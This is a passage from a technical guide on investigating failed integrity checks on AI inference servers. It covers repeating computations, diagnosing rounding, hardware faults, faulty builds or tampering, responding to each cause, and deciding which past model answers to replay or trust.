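- Direct reads don't work on files protected by fs-verity, so the operator has to read a copy of the disk on another machine.
- An intruder who controls the operating system can falsify all three readings. On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can save the memory from outside, which avoids this problem.

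### Repeating the computation

If the library is intact, the operator repeats the failed computation with the same input, batch size and kernel, so that the rounding is also the same.

| Same machine | Another machine of the same type | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| always fails | passes | a defective chip, or altered GPU code or weights |
| sometimes fails | passes | an intermittent hardware fault |
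| sometimes fails | sometimes fails | a kernel that adds in a varying order |
| always fails | fails in the same way | rounding, a miscompiled library, or the same altered software on both |
| never fails again | passes | a brief memory error, a fault in the checker, or a rare hardware fault |

In the first case, the operator can preserve the evidence and then restart the process, which reloads the code and weights from verified files. If the failure disappears, something had probably changed the GPU's memory. If it continues, the chip is probably defective.

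Repeating a check works well against random false alarms. If each check has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of two in a row is one in a trillion. The provider with 1,000 servers would see that about once in 1,900 years.

Repeating the calculation doesn't help if the alarm comes from rounding in a kernel that always adds in the same order. In the three-digit format from the first section, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 every time, on every correct machine that adds from left to right. The operator needs to compare this with a more precise calculation, which gives 1.008. Rounding can make each of the two additions wrong by up to 0.005, so it can explain the difference of 0.008 but not a result of 1.20.

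For a real matrix product, the operator can recompute the disputed entries in 64-bit arithmetic on a CPU. If the error is too large to come from rounding, repeating the calculation with an independent implementation or a clean build helps show whether the library is at fault.

Some defective chips produce errors that are easy to repeat once the operator has found an input that triggers them. The machine that Dixit and colleagues investigated failed only occasionally when its program used several cores. When they ran the program on one core at a time, they found that core 59 always gave 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which should be 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵².

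Other faults are much harder to reproduce. In Google's tests, the median defective CPU produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, according to Mitra and colleagues. That is about one every 1,200 hours, so a day-long general test would have only about a 2% chance of catching such a chip. Repeating the input that failed should improve the odds. If the server passes these tests, the operator can return it to less important work and run ABFT on it continuously for a while.

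### Responding to each cause

An unrecorded update needs the same checks as a new package before the operator accepts its hash as the new reference value. If it doesn't pass them, the operator should restore the previous version. If rounding caused the alarm, the operator can adjust the tolerance for the kernel and matrix shape that triggered it. Raising the tolerance everywhere would stop the alarms but also hide real faults.

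Operators should permanently remove defective hardware from service. Google promptly removes defective chips from its serving machines and sends fewer than 10% of them to the manufacturers for analysis. Mitra and colleagues report that the manufacturers found no fault in 36% of the chips they analysed, partly because the manufacturers often couldn't run Google's full workloads, so a chip that passes their tests may still be defective. An operator can replace a faulty memory module separately, but a GPU's memory is part of the card, so the operator has to replace the whole card. If bit flips happen only while a particular customer's program is running, the cause may be a Rowhammer attack, and replacing the memory won't remove the attacker.

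The remedy for a faulty build is to return every affected server to an earlier build. The earlier build may contain the same bug, so it needs to give the correct result on the computation that failed. NIST also advises checking backups for tampering and damage before restoring from them.

If someone has tampered with a library, the operator should treat the whole machine as compromised, because the intruder may have changed other things too. The operator should also find every other affected machine, fix the flaw that let the intruder in, and reinstall the software from verified sources. NIST says the operator may even need to replace the hardware if a highly sophisticated attacker was involved and the full extent of the attack is unknown.

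How far the damage can spread depends partly on how the provider separates its customers. With the Copy Fail flaw, an attacker in one container (an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel) may be able to take over the host, so every container on that machine is suspect. The CERT Coordination Center says the flaw can't directly be used to escape from a virtual machine, so the damage is limited to that virtual machine unless the attacker has another way out.

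Advice on when to replace passwords and keys also conflicts. CISA warns against resetting passwords too early, because an attacker probably has several credentials and may keep access through the others. After the March attack, however, LiteLLM told affected users to replace all their secrets immediately. Either can be right, depending on the attack. If malware has already sent keys to a thief, there is no reason to wait. If an intruder is still active on several machines, they could steal the new passwords too, so the operator should first isolate the affected machines and then replace all the credentials together from a clean computer.

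### Deciding which past outputs to trust

The suspect period begins at the last passed check that could have detected the fault and ends when the server stops handling requests. If a page matched its hash at 10:00 and differed at 10:01, a bit flip in that page could have affected only answers produced after 10:00. For tampering, the period should start at the earliest sign of access, because an attacker may have restored the page before each scan. For a faulty build, the period runs from installation to removal on each server, and these dates can vary widely, as they did for Anthropic's serving faults.

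The start of a hardware fault is harder to date, because earlier tests may have missed the fault. Of the chips that Google returned for analysis, 29% failed manufacturers' tests that they had previously passed, so some defects developed during use.

Google's failure rates give a rough idea of how many answers might be wrong. The median defective AI chip in training produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. Over 90 days, a chip with that rate would make about two errors, while the example server would produce about 75 million answers at the rate assumed in "What continuous checking costs". The estimate is very uncertain, since training differs from inference and some chips fail far more often, but it shows why replaying every answer may be a poor use of computing time.

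The operator can instead replay the answers with the most serious consequences first, then those whose inputs resemble the one that failed. Replaying a random sample helps estimate the share of answers affected. If 299 randomly chosen answers all match a trusted machine's, the operator can be 95% confident that the fault affected no more than about 1% of answers. That could still be 750,000 out of 75 million, so the operator can't conclude that any particular unchecked answer is correct.

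Errors can also spread beyond the original answer. In the case Dixit and colleagues studied, the faulty core calculated a file's size as zero, so the system didn't save the decompressed file, and other programs later found it missing. A language model's answer may be in a database, another model's training data or an installed program. The server may also have saved part of its key-value cache for later requests. The operator should delete any cache from the suspect period and trace where important outputs went.

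After tampering, the server's records are suspect too, so replays should use copies of the requests from another machine, and the operator has to replace any reference values recorded on the server during the suspect period. If the malware only stole data, the model's answers may be correct, but the operator should assume that the attacker read the requests and any secrets on the machine. NIST advises notifying affected customers and others as the law and contracts require.
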